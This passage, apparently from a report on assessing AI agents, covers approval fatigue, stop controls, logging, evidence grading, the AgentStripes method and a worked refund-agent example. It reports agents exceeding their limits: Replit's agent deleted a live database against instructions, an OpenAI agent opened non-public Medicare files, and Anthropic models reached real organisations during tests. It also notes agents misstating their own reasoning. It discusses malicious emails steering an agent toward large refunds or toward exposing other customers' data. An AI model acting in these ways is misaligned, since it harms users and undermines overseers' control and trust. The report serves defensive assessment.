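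Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't much more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't seem to review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be only that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close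 review more often than other developers did. An adopter therefore probably can't solve the problem with a training course about incidents.

The survey's figures come from people's own accounts of their habits, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the sample is representative. If anything, the figures may be too low, because some people may not know their own habits. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people whose attention to an agent's work often lapsed without their noticing.

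Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used code review records to study 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

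Better code could explain some of this, since the agents received updates during the seven months and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, but better code would need fewer comments too. The comparison with human-written code is more helpful, because approval rates for that code fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything.

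Reviewing a proposed change is also easier to put off than answering a permission prompt, which leaves the agent stopped halfway through a task. In this study, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

### Fewer approval points or more

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reviewing them, which is the best argument for fewer approval points. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems, and in 80 of these the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the study collected problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes well. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver, so a system that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat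 them as signs of trust.

But users can't reject an action they are never asked to approve. Operator's user would surely have preferred an extra prompt to an overpriced carton of eggs. Companies have to choose which actions need approval before they know how the agent will fail, and the more actions they exempt, the more they depend on having guessed those failures correctly.

Suppose the office agent takes 400 actions a day and the company has two hours for review. The reviewer can give every action 18 seconds or give the 40 riskiest three minutes each. If she notices 20 per cent of the harmful actions she reviews for 18 seconds and 70 per cent of those she reviews for three minutes, she will catch more by reviewing only the 40, as long as they include more than about 29 per cent of all the harmful actions (20 divided by 70). I made up these catch rates for illustration, and neither Wu and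 colleagues nor Yu and colleagues measured anything similar.

The shorter list therefore seems better for most agents, provided that it includes every serious and irreversible action and fixed limits cover the rest. Removing prompts needn't mean giving up control. Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code usage records in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. There is a good case for more approval points during the first weeks, when the company is still learning which actions go wrong.

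The company can measure its catch rate by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue, such as a flight on the wrong date, and counting how many the reviewer rejects. If she approves most of them, she needs fewer requests or better previews. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

### Stopping the agent

On 20 August 2026, the NCSC advised that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice. It is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, but the advice on stopping them is useful to any adopter.

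The NCSC points out that ending the agent's own process may not be enough. The organisation may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. It should know in advance who can do each, particularly if the supplier runs the model. After the agent has stopped, a second agent or a scheduled job may still be able to use the same credentials.

An assessor can test the stop control by having the agent send ten emails to test addresses, pressing stop after the third and counting how many arrive. The assessor should also check what the agent leaves unfinished. If it has booked a flight but not the hotel, someone has to be told so that they can complete or cancel the trip.

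People may also want to correct an agent without stopping it. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that this didn't work, and had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. A supplier that advertises the ability to "steer" an agent should show that the agent follows a correction partway through a task.

The NCSC suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours, when more people can watch them, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. An agent that runs overnight needs either someone awake to monitor it or an automatic limit that stops it.

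### Tracing and reversing what it did

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 per cent of developers said they required approval or warnings before their agents took risky actions, but only 20 per cent said they logged or audited what the agents did. Without a log, a company can't check whether anyone gave the required approval.

The NCSC recommends keeping the agent's transcripts together with records from the surrounding systems, such as access logs and network traffic. The second set of records matters because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its reasons around 10 per cent of the time, and sounded confident anyway. (Detailed logs also hold personal data, so the company has to limit who reads them and for how long it keeps them.)

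The best way to test a log is to start with a consequence and trace it back to the original request. For example, the assessor picks a charge from the card statement, and the company has to find the order, the approval, the preview the reviewer saw and the employee's request. Starting from the request is easier but less realistic, because in a real incident the company usually learns of the consequence first.

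Outsiders may need to trace an action too. If the office agent floods a hotel's website with requests, the hotel needs to know whom to contact. The NCSC encourages organisations to make this easy, for instance by using internet addresses that the hotel can look up or by adding identifying information to the agent's messages.

The company should know which of the agent's actions can be undone, how long each can be undone for, and how long it usually takes someone to notice a mistake. A 24-hour cancellation period gives little protection if employees check their bookings once a week. The assessor can ask the company to cancel a test order and see whether the money is refunded, since an untested procedure may not work.

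### Responding to an incident

In Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month Special* (2026), a podcast, the law firm offers ten questions that in-house lawyers can ask their colleagues. In shortened form:

1. Do high-risk agents receive meaningful scrutiny and testing?
2. Have business leaders and engineers had training in reducing the risks?
3. Does the security team believe that the right controls are in place?
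4. Does the company log agents' activities and receive alerts about them?
5. Could it shut agents down or limit the effects of their actions?
6. Could it quickly assemble the right people, who all know their roles?
7. Do people know who makes the critical decisions about containment?
8. Is there a written response plan?
9. Has the company practised likely scenarios?
10. Do its contracts reduce the risk as far as the market allows?

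Half of the list, questions five to nine, covers what happens after something has gone wrong. Most of the question sets in earlier sections cover this only briefly. The list's weakness is that a colleague can answer nearly every question with "yes", and the third is even about what the security team believes. The ninth, about rehearsal, is probably the most useful because a rehearsal also tests the answers to questions five to eight.

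A rehearsal for the office agent could start at six o'clock on a Friday evening, with the agent ordering laptops for an address nobody recognises. The organiser notes who discovers the problem and how, the time taken to stop the agent, whether its payment card still works afterwards, and who contacts the shops. The rehearsal also shows whether everybody agrees on who should decide between stopping only this agent and stopping all the company's agents.

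In July 2026, staff at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, detected unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That is fast, but AISI has specialists who were already watching for such incidents, and the hour doesn't include any time before the discovery. An assessor should ask a supplier how long it takes to notice an incident and how long it takes to contain it.

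The plan should also name the person who decides whether to tell a regulator. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said rules on reporting AI incidents are likely to be part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

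These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the second applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

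An agent that orders office supplies will normally fall outside Article 14, while one that screens job applicants will usually fall within it. Article 14 doesn't specify how many actions a person should approve, so a company can't comply just by adding approval prompts. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect it to conflict with the shortcuts they observed, since a reviewer who trusts the agent on every unfamiliar subject shows the tendency that the law is meant to help people resist. A company that signs a three-year contract for a recruitment agent at the end of 2026 will still be using it when the duties begin, so it should ask the supplier now how the design will meet each one.

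## Judging the answers and reaching a decision

By now an assessor may have dozens of answers, from a sales manager's email to a folder of test results. The assessor still has to decide how far to trust each one, whether any of them rules the agent out, and what the adopter should do. Suppose a retailer wants an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds.

### Five grades of evidence

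The retailer asks the supplier whether a person has to approve every refund above $100, and the supplier says yes. If that answer is wrong, the person who gave it is more likely to be mistaken, or thinking of something else, than lying. They may have in mind the newest version of the product, for example, or a setting that the retailer would have to switch on. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical conflict, in which an agent can only read data according to a policy, but its credentials also let it write. The paper is a working draft of a standard record for financial firms' agents, produced by the non-profit MLCommons and others. In each part of the record, the firm would state whether it measured the information, took it from the settings, took it from a document, relied on a named person's word or doesn't have it.

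An assessor can use a similar ladder for any answer. Here are five possible replies to the retailer's question.

| Grade | Reply | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | The sales manager writes, "Yes, a person approves anything above $100" | She may be mistaken |
| 2. Document | The manual describes an approval step for large refunds | The retailer's installation may not use it |
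| 3. Configuration | The retailer's settings show that the step is on, with a limit of $100 | The setting may not work, or the agent may get round it with two refunds of $60 |
| 4. Observed run | Staff request 20 refunds above $100 in a test shop, and all 20 wait for approval | Staff tried only what they thought of |
| 5. Independent test | A security firm with no stake in the sale tries 300 ways to get past the limit and reports how many worked | The product may have changed since |

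These grades describe how well the evidence supports an answer, not how good the control is. If the security firm finds 40 ways past the limit, the retailer has excellent evidence that the control is bad. The assessor should therefore record both the strength of the evidence and the quality of the control.

A higher grade isn't always worth the effort. An assessor who wants to know whether the agent can change customers' passwords would learn more from its list of permissions than from 20 runs in which it didn't try. An independent test may also cost more than any loss a small agent could cause. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance. At the first, the firm compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, a qualified outsider runs the tests. They expect the first two to be cheap enough for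 low-risk agents and would use the third for riskier ones.

Sometimes a reviewer can only honestly answer "unknown". *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype that reviews agents built by a company's own staff. A review counts as successful only if it separates confirmed evidence from risks and unknowns, makes no claims about settings it can't see, and proposes a fix an owner or administrator could carry out. A reviewer who hasn't seen the payment settings can meet that standard by saying so, because someone can then get them, but not by writing "probably fine".

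### Averages and minimum requirements

Once the answers are graded, they can be combined into a single score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes an index that combines four scores from 0 to 100, covering an agent's behaviour, operating context, compliance and governance. A single number helps a manager with 40 agents decide which to look at first, but it is a poor basis for approving any one of them. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for turning an organisation's aims and duties into requirements for its agents, warns that an overall accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors.

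To see how, imagine that the retailer rates two agents on ten controls and approves any agent that averages at least 70.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine other controls | 95 each | 65 each |
| Refund limit | 0 | 65 |
| Average | 85.5 | 65 |
| Average if the refund limit counts three times | 71.25 | 65 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 65 |

Agent A passes, although nothing stops it from refunding any amount to anyone. It still passes when the refund limit counts three times as much as the other controls. Agent B fails despite having no serious gap. Requiring a score of at least 60 on every control would reverse both results. Canada's impact assessment has a similar weakness when it adds up points for safeguards.

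Minimum requirements can also cause a good agent to be rejected because of one wrong rating. If an assessor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing each of ten requirements, and the mistakes are independent, a sound agent will fail at least one about 40 per cent of the time. The retailer should keep the list short and reserve it for faults that no other strength can offset. Hsu and colleagues call such requirements "floors", and an agent that fails a safety floor can't be approved, whatever its average. In their example of an agent that drafts reports on suspicious transactions, one floor is that it must not invent facts.

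Once an agent has met the minimums, averages become useful again, but they should cover the agent and its human reviewers together, not the agent alone. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mainly from the company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases of auditing patients' records. For each system, they looked for the rule that needed the least human review to make the combined result reliable enough, then tested that rule unchanged on other cases. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases on its own and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To reach the same target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to pick out.

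At 1,000 cases a day and three minutes per review, that difference is almost five hours of work every day. (A target of 76 per cent would be far too low for refunds, since nearly a quarter of them could be wrong.)

### AgentStripes and its 30 repositories

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) combines a score with minimum requirements. The paper gives an unusually open account of what goes wrong when people try to grade agents this way. All five authors work at Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, and they both designed and evaluated the method.

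AgentStripes places one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". It covers 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a limit on steps, time or spending, and whether actions with real effects wait for approval. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A separate grade for the strength of the evidence determines how much credit the rating gets in the score and, for the main safety behaviours, also limits the level the agent can reach.

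| Where the evidence comes from | Credit | Highest level possible |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| The developer's own runs | 0.85 | 4 |
| Published tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
| The assessor's own sandbox | 1.00 | 6 |
| Tests independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

Naik and colleagues calculate the score by dividing each rating by three, multiplying it by the credit, and giving more weight to capabilities whose absence could do more harm. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation can therefore score higher (3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50) than an adequate one that the assessor can find in the code (2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47), although most buyers would prefer the second. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report the ratings and the evidence separately alongside the score.

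The minimum requirements then cap the level. An agent stays at 0 if, for example, its published code contains a working password, and at 1 if any of its main safeguards is less than adequate. Levels above 2 require evidence from runs. To show that an agent keeps untrusted material separate from its instructions, testers must try at least 20 injection attacks that the developer hasn't seen, five times each, and none may trigger a consequential action. This is much better evidence than a statement in a manual, but an agent could still pass by luck. If one in ten new attacks reliably worked on an agent, the agent would still pass about 12 per cent of the time.

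Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public repositories of Python agents. Three language-model judges read a selection of each repository's documentation and code, while fixed programs looked for facts such as exposed passwords and checked that the judges' quotations were real. The team did not run the agents to collect evidence for these levels, so no agent could score above level 2, however good its safeguards.

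| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 17 |
| Level 2 | 1 |
| Undecided between 0 and 1 | 9 |
| Undecided between 1 and 2 | 3 |

On their scores alone, 18 of the repositories would have reached level 3 and another would have reached level 4. The safety requirements held back 20 of the 30. The judges most often found inadequate isolation of generated code (16 repositories) and inadequate control of consequential actions (15). Three frameworks for building agents failed the safety requirements only because they offered a safeguard but left it off by default. Their developers could truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you support this?", so an assessor should ask which safeguards are on by default.

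The 12 undecided cases reflect the assessment more than the agents. Judges saw a median of 11 files per repository, while the median agent folder held more than 130. Whenever the judges couldn't rate a required capability, the material they asked for was in the release but not among the files they saw.

This also affected how repeatable the levels were. When a new panel judged the same evidence, 27 of the 30 repositories got the same level. In a separate comparison, where both the panel and the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did, which is no better than chance. Individual ratings were more consistent. Where both panels gave a rating, they agreed exactly 84 per cent of the time, but one missing rating on a required capability is enough to change the level. Two human assessors could easily disagree for the same reason, so each should keep a list of what they read.

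Even the result of 27 out of 30 may overstate how well the method works. The judges all came from one family of models and may share the same blind spots, and no human rated the repositories for comparison. The judges were also unreliable at deciding whether an agent adequately separated untrusted input, which a retailer would want to know about an agent that reads strangers' emails.

Naik and colleagues chose the thresholds by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing results. Lowering the safety threshold by one point would change the level of 13 repositories. Nobody has validated the levels, so there is no evidence yet that an agent with more stripes fails less often. Naik and colleagues say that a level isn't meant for deciding whether to deploy an agent. If a supplier advertises "three stripes", the retailer should ask to see the runs behind the claim.

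### A checklist that includes methods

A retailer that wants to collect better evidence itself could start with Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, an article from August. Their checklist has ten questions, and each comes with advice on how to do what it asks. In shortened form:

| Stage | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Do you record what the agent does? | Log every reasoning step, tool call and result in a searchable form |
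| Before launch | Do you know how it tends to fail in your field? | Have experts review a sample of runs and list the critical failures |
| Before launch | Have you set acceptance criteria? | Set measurable targets for correctness, safety and compliance |
| Before launch | Have you tested the whole process? | Run complete tasks in a realistic test environment and check what changed in files, databases and outside services |
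| Before launch | Have you arranged human oversight and rollback? | Decide which decisions people review beforehand, afterwards or not at all |
| Early use | Do you monitor how it works? | Set alerts for unusual tool calls and repeated failures |
| Early use | Can users report problems? | Link each report to the record of that run |
| Early use | Do you try to rescue failed tasks? | Have the agent retry, or restart it from the fault with a correction |
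| Later | Do you store lessons from past runs? | Add them to the agent's instructions, memory or tools, then check that it improves |
| Later | Do you report how thorough your tests are? | Report the range of situations and failures covered, as well as the pass rate |

The methods make it harder for a supplier to answer with just "yes". A supplier that claims to have tested the whole process should, for example, be able to show which database records changed. The last question can expose gaps in what the tests cover. Huo and colleagues cite research that found only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests in open-source agent projects concerned matters such as security, performance and resilience.

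Some of the advice needs care. The oversight question covers rollback, but its method doesn't explain how to reverse anything. Letting the agent retry is sensible for a failed search, but if a refund went through and the confirmation didn't arrive, a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The checklist also has no separate question on privacy, even though its first method creates a detailed record of customers' messages. "Risk-free" is an overstatement, since the article acknowledges that well-tested agents still fail in use.

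The biggest gap is that the organisation has to set every pass mark itself. *AI-GRACE* lists what a proper test requirement should specify: the claim, the method, the criterion for passing, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. For the refund agent, one requirement might read:

> The claim is that version 4.2 never reveals one customer's order to another. Testers send 300 emails from test accounts, in the usual mix of languages and at the usual daily volume. The version fails if it makes even one such disclosure. A result of zero disclosures would still be consistent with a true disclosure rate of up to 1 per cent.

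### The refund agent

The retailer now has answers to six questions. In the supplier's proposed version, the agent pays refunds of up to $100 by itself and sends larger ones to an employee for approval.

| Question | Answer | Evidence grade | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security:** What is the most it can refund without approval? | $100. Staff sent 20 larger refunds straight to the payment system without an approval, and it refused them all | 4, observed run | Good |
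| **Security:** How often do malicious emails succeed? | "About 1 per cent", in the supplier's report on the previous version | 2, document | Unknown for this version |
| **Privacy:** Whose orders can it read? | The supplier says only the sender's, but the settings allow every order | 3, configuration | Fails |
| **Privacy:** When does the supplier delete customers' emails? | After 90 days, according to its policy | 2, document | Unknown |
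| **Oversight:** Do reviewers catch wrong refunds? | In a trial, they approved nine of ten deliberately wrong requests | 4, observed run | Fails |
| **Oversight:** Can someone stop the agent at once? | "Yes", says the customer service manager | 1, statement | Unknown |

Two of the three best-supported answers are bad news, so an average of the evidence grades would tell the retailer nothing useful.

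The failed review also undermines the $100 limit. A malicious email could lead the agent to request a $2,000 refund, and the reviewer would probably approve it. Hsu and colleagues would classify this agent by what happens in practice, so if the logs show that people approve almost everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

The retailer can estimate what this would cost. If it receives 200 malicious emails a month and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, two succeed on average. If each success yields $2,000, the expected loss is $4,000 a month. A firm cap of $100 on every refund would cut that by 95 per cent, to $200, although it wouldn't stop any of the attacks.

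These are averages, and some months will be worse. If the attempts are independent, five or more will succeed in about one month out of 20. But attempts often succeed or fail together, and if all 200 succeeded, the loss would be $20,000 with the cap and $400,000 at $2,000 each. The retailer therefore also needs a limit on the daily total. It normally pays about $1,200 a day in small refunds, so a daily limit of $2,000 would rarely delay an honest customer.

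The 1 per cent is also the least reliable number in the calculation, because it comes from a document about an older version. If the true rate is 5 per cent, ten attacks succeed in an average month, and the loss is $1,000 with the cap or $20,000 without it. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failed attacks in a row, and even then a real attacker might find an attack they hadn't thought of. The two payment limits hold whatever the rate is, so they are a much safer basis for a decision.

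A payment limit would not fix the privacy failure, because the agent can read every order and an email could cause it to reveal another customer's address. If that customer were hiding from a violent former partner, a refund could not undo the harm. The retailer should make it a minimum requirement that the agent cannot give one customer access to another's orders, and refuse to launch until the supplier has fixed the problem.

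### Approval with conditions

*AI-GRACE* lists four possible responses to a failed test: redesign the agent, strengthen its controls, reduce its scope or don't deploy it. The retailer uses the first three. It changes how the agent gets access to orders, adds the daily limit, and leaves refunds above $100 entirely to staff, so that the agent can no longer request them. It then approves the agent for three months, on these conditions:

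| Condition | Owner | Evidence required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system refuses any refund by the agent above $100, and all its refunds after $2,000 in a day | Ruth Keane, payments manager | Direct tests of both limits | Before launch |
| The agent can open an order only after the customer has signed in | Daniel Osei, IT manager | 300 test emails asking for other people's orders, with no disclosures | Before launch |
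| Someone can stop the agent at any hour | Lena Marsh, customer service manager | A timed test that also checks for refunds still in the queue | Before launch |
| The current version resists malicious emails | Daniel Osei, IT manager | Results of 300 attacks using at least ten techniques | 30 days after launch |
| The supplier deletes emails after 90 days | Tom Reyes, data protection officer | A search for a test email on day 91 | 91 days after launch |

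The second condition will annoy some customers, who would rather send an email. But anyone can forge a sender's address, so an agent that relied on it would hand over orders to anyone who sent a convincing email.

The retailer can accept the risk of launching before the attack test because it can lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds, and the payments manager checks the total every morning. If the agent could pay $2,000 at a time with no daily limit, the test would have to come first.

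An approval also needs a list of events that reopen it. Hsu and colleagues would have each record state how long it is valid and which changes void it, such as a new use, more consequential actions, the removal of an important control, a new owner, or a change of model that could alter the behaviour people tested. They haven't settled which changes need a full reassessment and which need only a few repeated tests. The retailer's version is a reasonable start:

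| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or the agent's instructions | Repeat the attack test and the test of access to orders |
| The agent gets a new tool or source of data | Update its description and ask all six questions again |
| Someone proposes a higher refund limit | Recalculate the losses and test the new limit |
| One of the owners leaves | Name a replacement the same day, or stop the agent |
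| The agent reveals a customer's data to somebody else | Stop it and investigate before restarting |
| Wrong refunds exceed $500 in a month | Stop it and investigate before restarting |
| Three months pass | Renew the approval or let it lapse |

An agent that learns from its past runs, as Huo and colleagues recommend, is awkward to manage this way because its instructions or memory could change every day. The retailer could collect the lessons, add them once a month, and then run the same tests as for any other change to the instructions.

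The approval should lapse after three months unless someone renews it, and the agent should lose its access to the payment system that day. Hsu and colleagues mention a similar option, in which a record expires after a set number of days unless someone confirms it with fresh information. The deadline gives whoever depends on the agent a good reason to run the tests on time, whereas they would have a reason to delay if the approval continued until somebody objected.

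## How the question sets are used and whether they help

The retailer in the previous section changed its refund agent because of what the assessment found. For published question sets to have the same effect in real organisations, those organisations have to know about a set, complete it, and change what they deploy because of the answers. There is some evidence that the first two happen and very little that the third does.

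### Knowing, completing and changing

The Singapore framework has the clearest public evidence of engagement. More than 60 companies sent feedback in its first four months, and IMDA thanks its contributors by name, including Google, Mastercard and the bank DBS. This shows that these organisations know the framework, but not how many others do. Some also have a commercial interest in it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering, for example, tests other companies' agents.

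It is easiest to tell whether people complete a question set when someone requires them to, as with Canada's impact assessment and the HECVAT at the University of Massachusetts. But both predate today's agents, and a requirement doesn't show that people answer carefully. The Singapore framework has no form to submit, so a company can say it follows it without giving anyone a completed assessment.

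Even when an organisation completes assessments, outsiders may never see them. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an audit of the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia carries out privacy impact assessments for high-risk projects, but the auditors found poor record-keeping and no public consultation in any of the assessments they examined. The agency publishes only the titles and dates. Of 18 freedom of information requests for these assessments since 2020, one succeeded, and the agency refused 14 on grounds of legal privilege. These weren't assessments of agents, but if an agent assessment went unpublished, outsiders would likewise be unable to compare its predictions with what happened later.

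The main evidence that a framework changes deployments comes from the case studies published with the Singapore framework. According to *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, IMDA asked for examples of how to deploy agents responsibly, so companies whose agents failed or that gave up on the framework halfway through had little reason to reply.

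The framework also can't have prompted GovTech's sensible early precautions, because GovTech began giving its developers coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework came out. GovTech started with its own staff and low-risk systems, and didn't let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Its practices may instead have influenced the framework, since IMDA says it collected current practices from government agencies and companies.

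The pharmaceutical company MSD comes closer to showing that answers affect deployment. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions and how closely people oversee them. The lowest levels get a quick review, the middle levels an impact assessment, and the highest an architecture review with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building a system to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until it is in place. But this is MSD's own scheme, and the case study doesn't report how many agents MSD has delayed, changed or refused because of it.

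A trial by Google and three Singapore agencies is a better example of a question that helped uncover a problem. They tested whether an agent that helps people apply for social assistance would leave out irrelevant personal details. The agent included them in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed it had to use everything it received. A company that only asked "Does the agent practise data minimisation?" would probably not have discovered this.

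Interviews with developers don't settle whether governance questions prompt such changes. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers interviewed 35 people at IBM who had built agents for users. Each participant drew a diagram of one risk they had tried to reduce, showing its causes and consequences and the controls for each. IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools, but the researchers didn't assess how well these covered the risks of agents. They also recruited people with experience of addressing such risks, who may be more careful than other developers.

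The larger survey by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, covered developers' own habits. Measuring the effect of question sets would require asking organisations which set they last completed, for which agent, and what they changed as a result. No public survey of agent governance seems to have included these questions. A question such as "Do you have an AI governance framework?" would be as weak in a survey as in a supplier questionnaire. A survey sponsor that sells governance software also has a reason to prefer questions that make companies look unprepared.

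### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of a question set for AI agents by giving it to some teams but not others and comparing the agents they deployed.

The closest evidence on whether the question sets help comes from a small experiment on code review, reported in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first examined 50 public software projects on GitHub. General rules for contributors were common, but no project had a complete set of rules for deciding how risky an agent's contribution was, what evidence it needed and who had to confirm it. The researchers designed a file that sets out such rules. Contributors and their agents use the file to prepare evidence for the reviewer.

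Fifteen people then reviewed contributions with and without these materials, producing 75 results. Reviewers identified the correct risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the materials and 15 of 37 without them. They also rated the support they received 6.14 out of 7 with the materials, compared with 3.27 without. In a separate check, another 15 people used the file to prepare 45 contributions. All the final packages stated the main facts about risk and responsibility correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check.

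This large difference is good evidence that a shared structure helps reviewers find what a project's team wants them to know. But identifying a risk label is easier than finding a fault in the code, and the results don't show that reviewers catch more bad code. The 75 results also come from only 15 people, and the researchers were testing their own design.

Older research on checklists explains why an organisation might want one even without proof that it improves the product. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) used interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to develop a checklist for finding and reducing unfairness in AI systems. Most participants liked the idea. Their companies usually relied on individuals who cared about fairness to raise problems,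 and these people worried about their careers. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no official point for raising concerns.

A checklist could give people a reason to raise concerns and give their teams time to respond. A study participant explained that when time is short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". This seems likely to be true for teams building agents too, especially if removing a permission would delay a launch. The study recorded what practitioners wanted and feared from a checklist, but didn't measure whether their products became fairer.

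Madaio and colleagues also looked at the use of checklists in other fields. After several airline crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused checklists, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that they thought other checks already covered, and sometimes missed critical actions. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists at all. Later medical studies found that lists worked better when staff helped design them and the items suited people's roles.

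Many agent question sets have the same weakness as the manufacturers' lists, because people outside the organisation wrote them for a wide range of readers. In a later paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues warn that general-purpose resources can be too unspecific for people to use. An adopter should therefore expect to rewrite a published set before using it, with help from the people who run the agent.

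For security questionnaires, the most useful study would compare suppliers' answers with independent measurements of their security. The AI Risk Quadrant found that most claimed defences lacked independent verification, but an unverified defence may still work. Single cases can't replace such a study either. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that an intruder used stolen credentials to get into Beacon, whose customer database serves more than 1,000 charities and other organisations. According to its website, Beacon held two security certifications, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus. The breach shows that certified companies can be hacked, but not whether they are hacked less often than others.

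A company with enough agents could run a better study. It could randomly choose half of its teams to complete a question set before launch, while the others keep their usual review. A tester who doesn't know which teams used the questions could then check the agents for unnecessary permissions. Suppose half of agents normally launch with at least one such permission, and the questions reduce this to one in five. A trial with 20 agents in each group would have only about a 50 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, compared with about 80 per cent for 40 in each group. Serious incidents are probably too rare for one company to compare in this way.

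### Three incidents and the questions that came before them

Another approach is to look for published questions that addressed the faults behind known incidents. Hindsight makes the question sets look more useful than they are, because someone who knows what went wrong can find the right item among hundreds. But this approach also misses cases where an organisation asked a good question and fixed the problem before it caused an incident. Some of the questions below are reworded recommendations, and the answers are invented.

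| Incident | Relevant question | Available beforehand? | Answer that would have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes live data, July 2025 | How do you decide which actions need approval, and how reliably does the system enforce this? (Joshi) | Yes, since April 2025 | "We tell the agent to leave live data alone, but it has permission to delete it" |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | If the agent attempts unauthorised access, what stops it, and when does a person find out? (IMDA) | Yes, since May 2026 at the latest | "We would find out when we reviewed old records" |
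| Anthropic models reach real organisations during tests, disclosed July 2026 | What can the agent reach from its test environment, and has anyone tried to get out? (IMDA) | The first half probably since January 2026, the second since May | "It has no internet access, as far as we know" |

Replit is a platform on which people build software by describing what they want. Its agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to make changes. This is another case where an agent was told not to do something but still had permission to do it. Joshi's question about enforcement had been public for three months by then, and Shavit and colleagues had recommended limits and approval points in 2023. Willison's lethal trifecta, then a month old, would not have helped, because there was no attacker.

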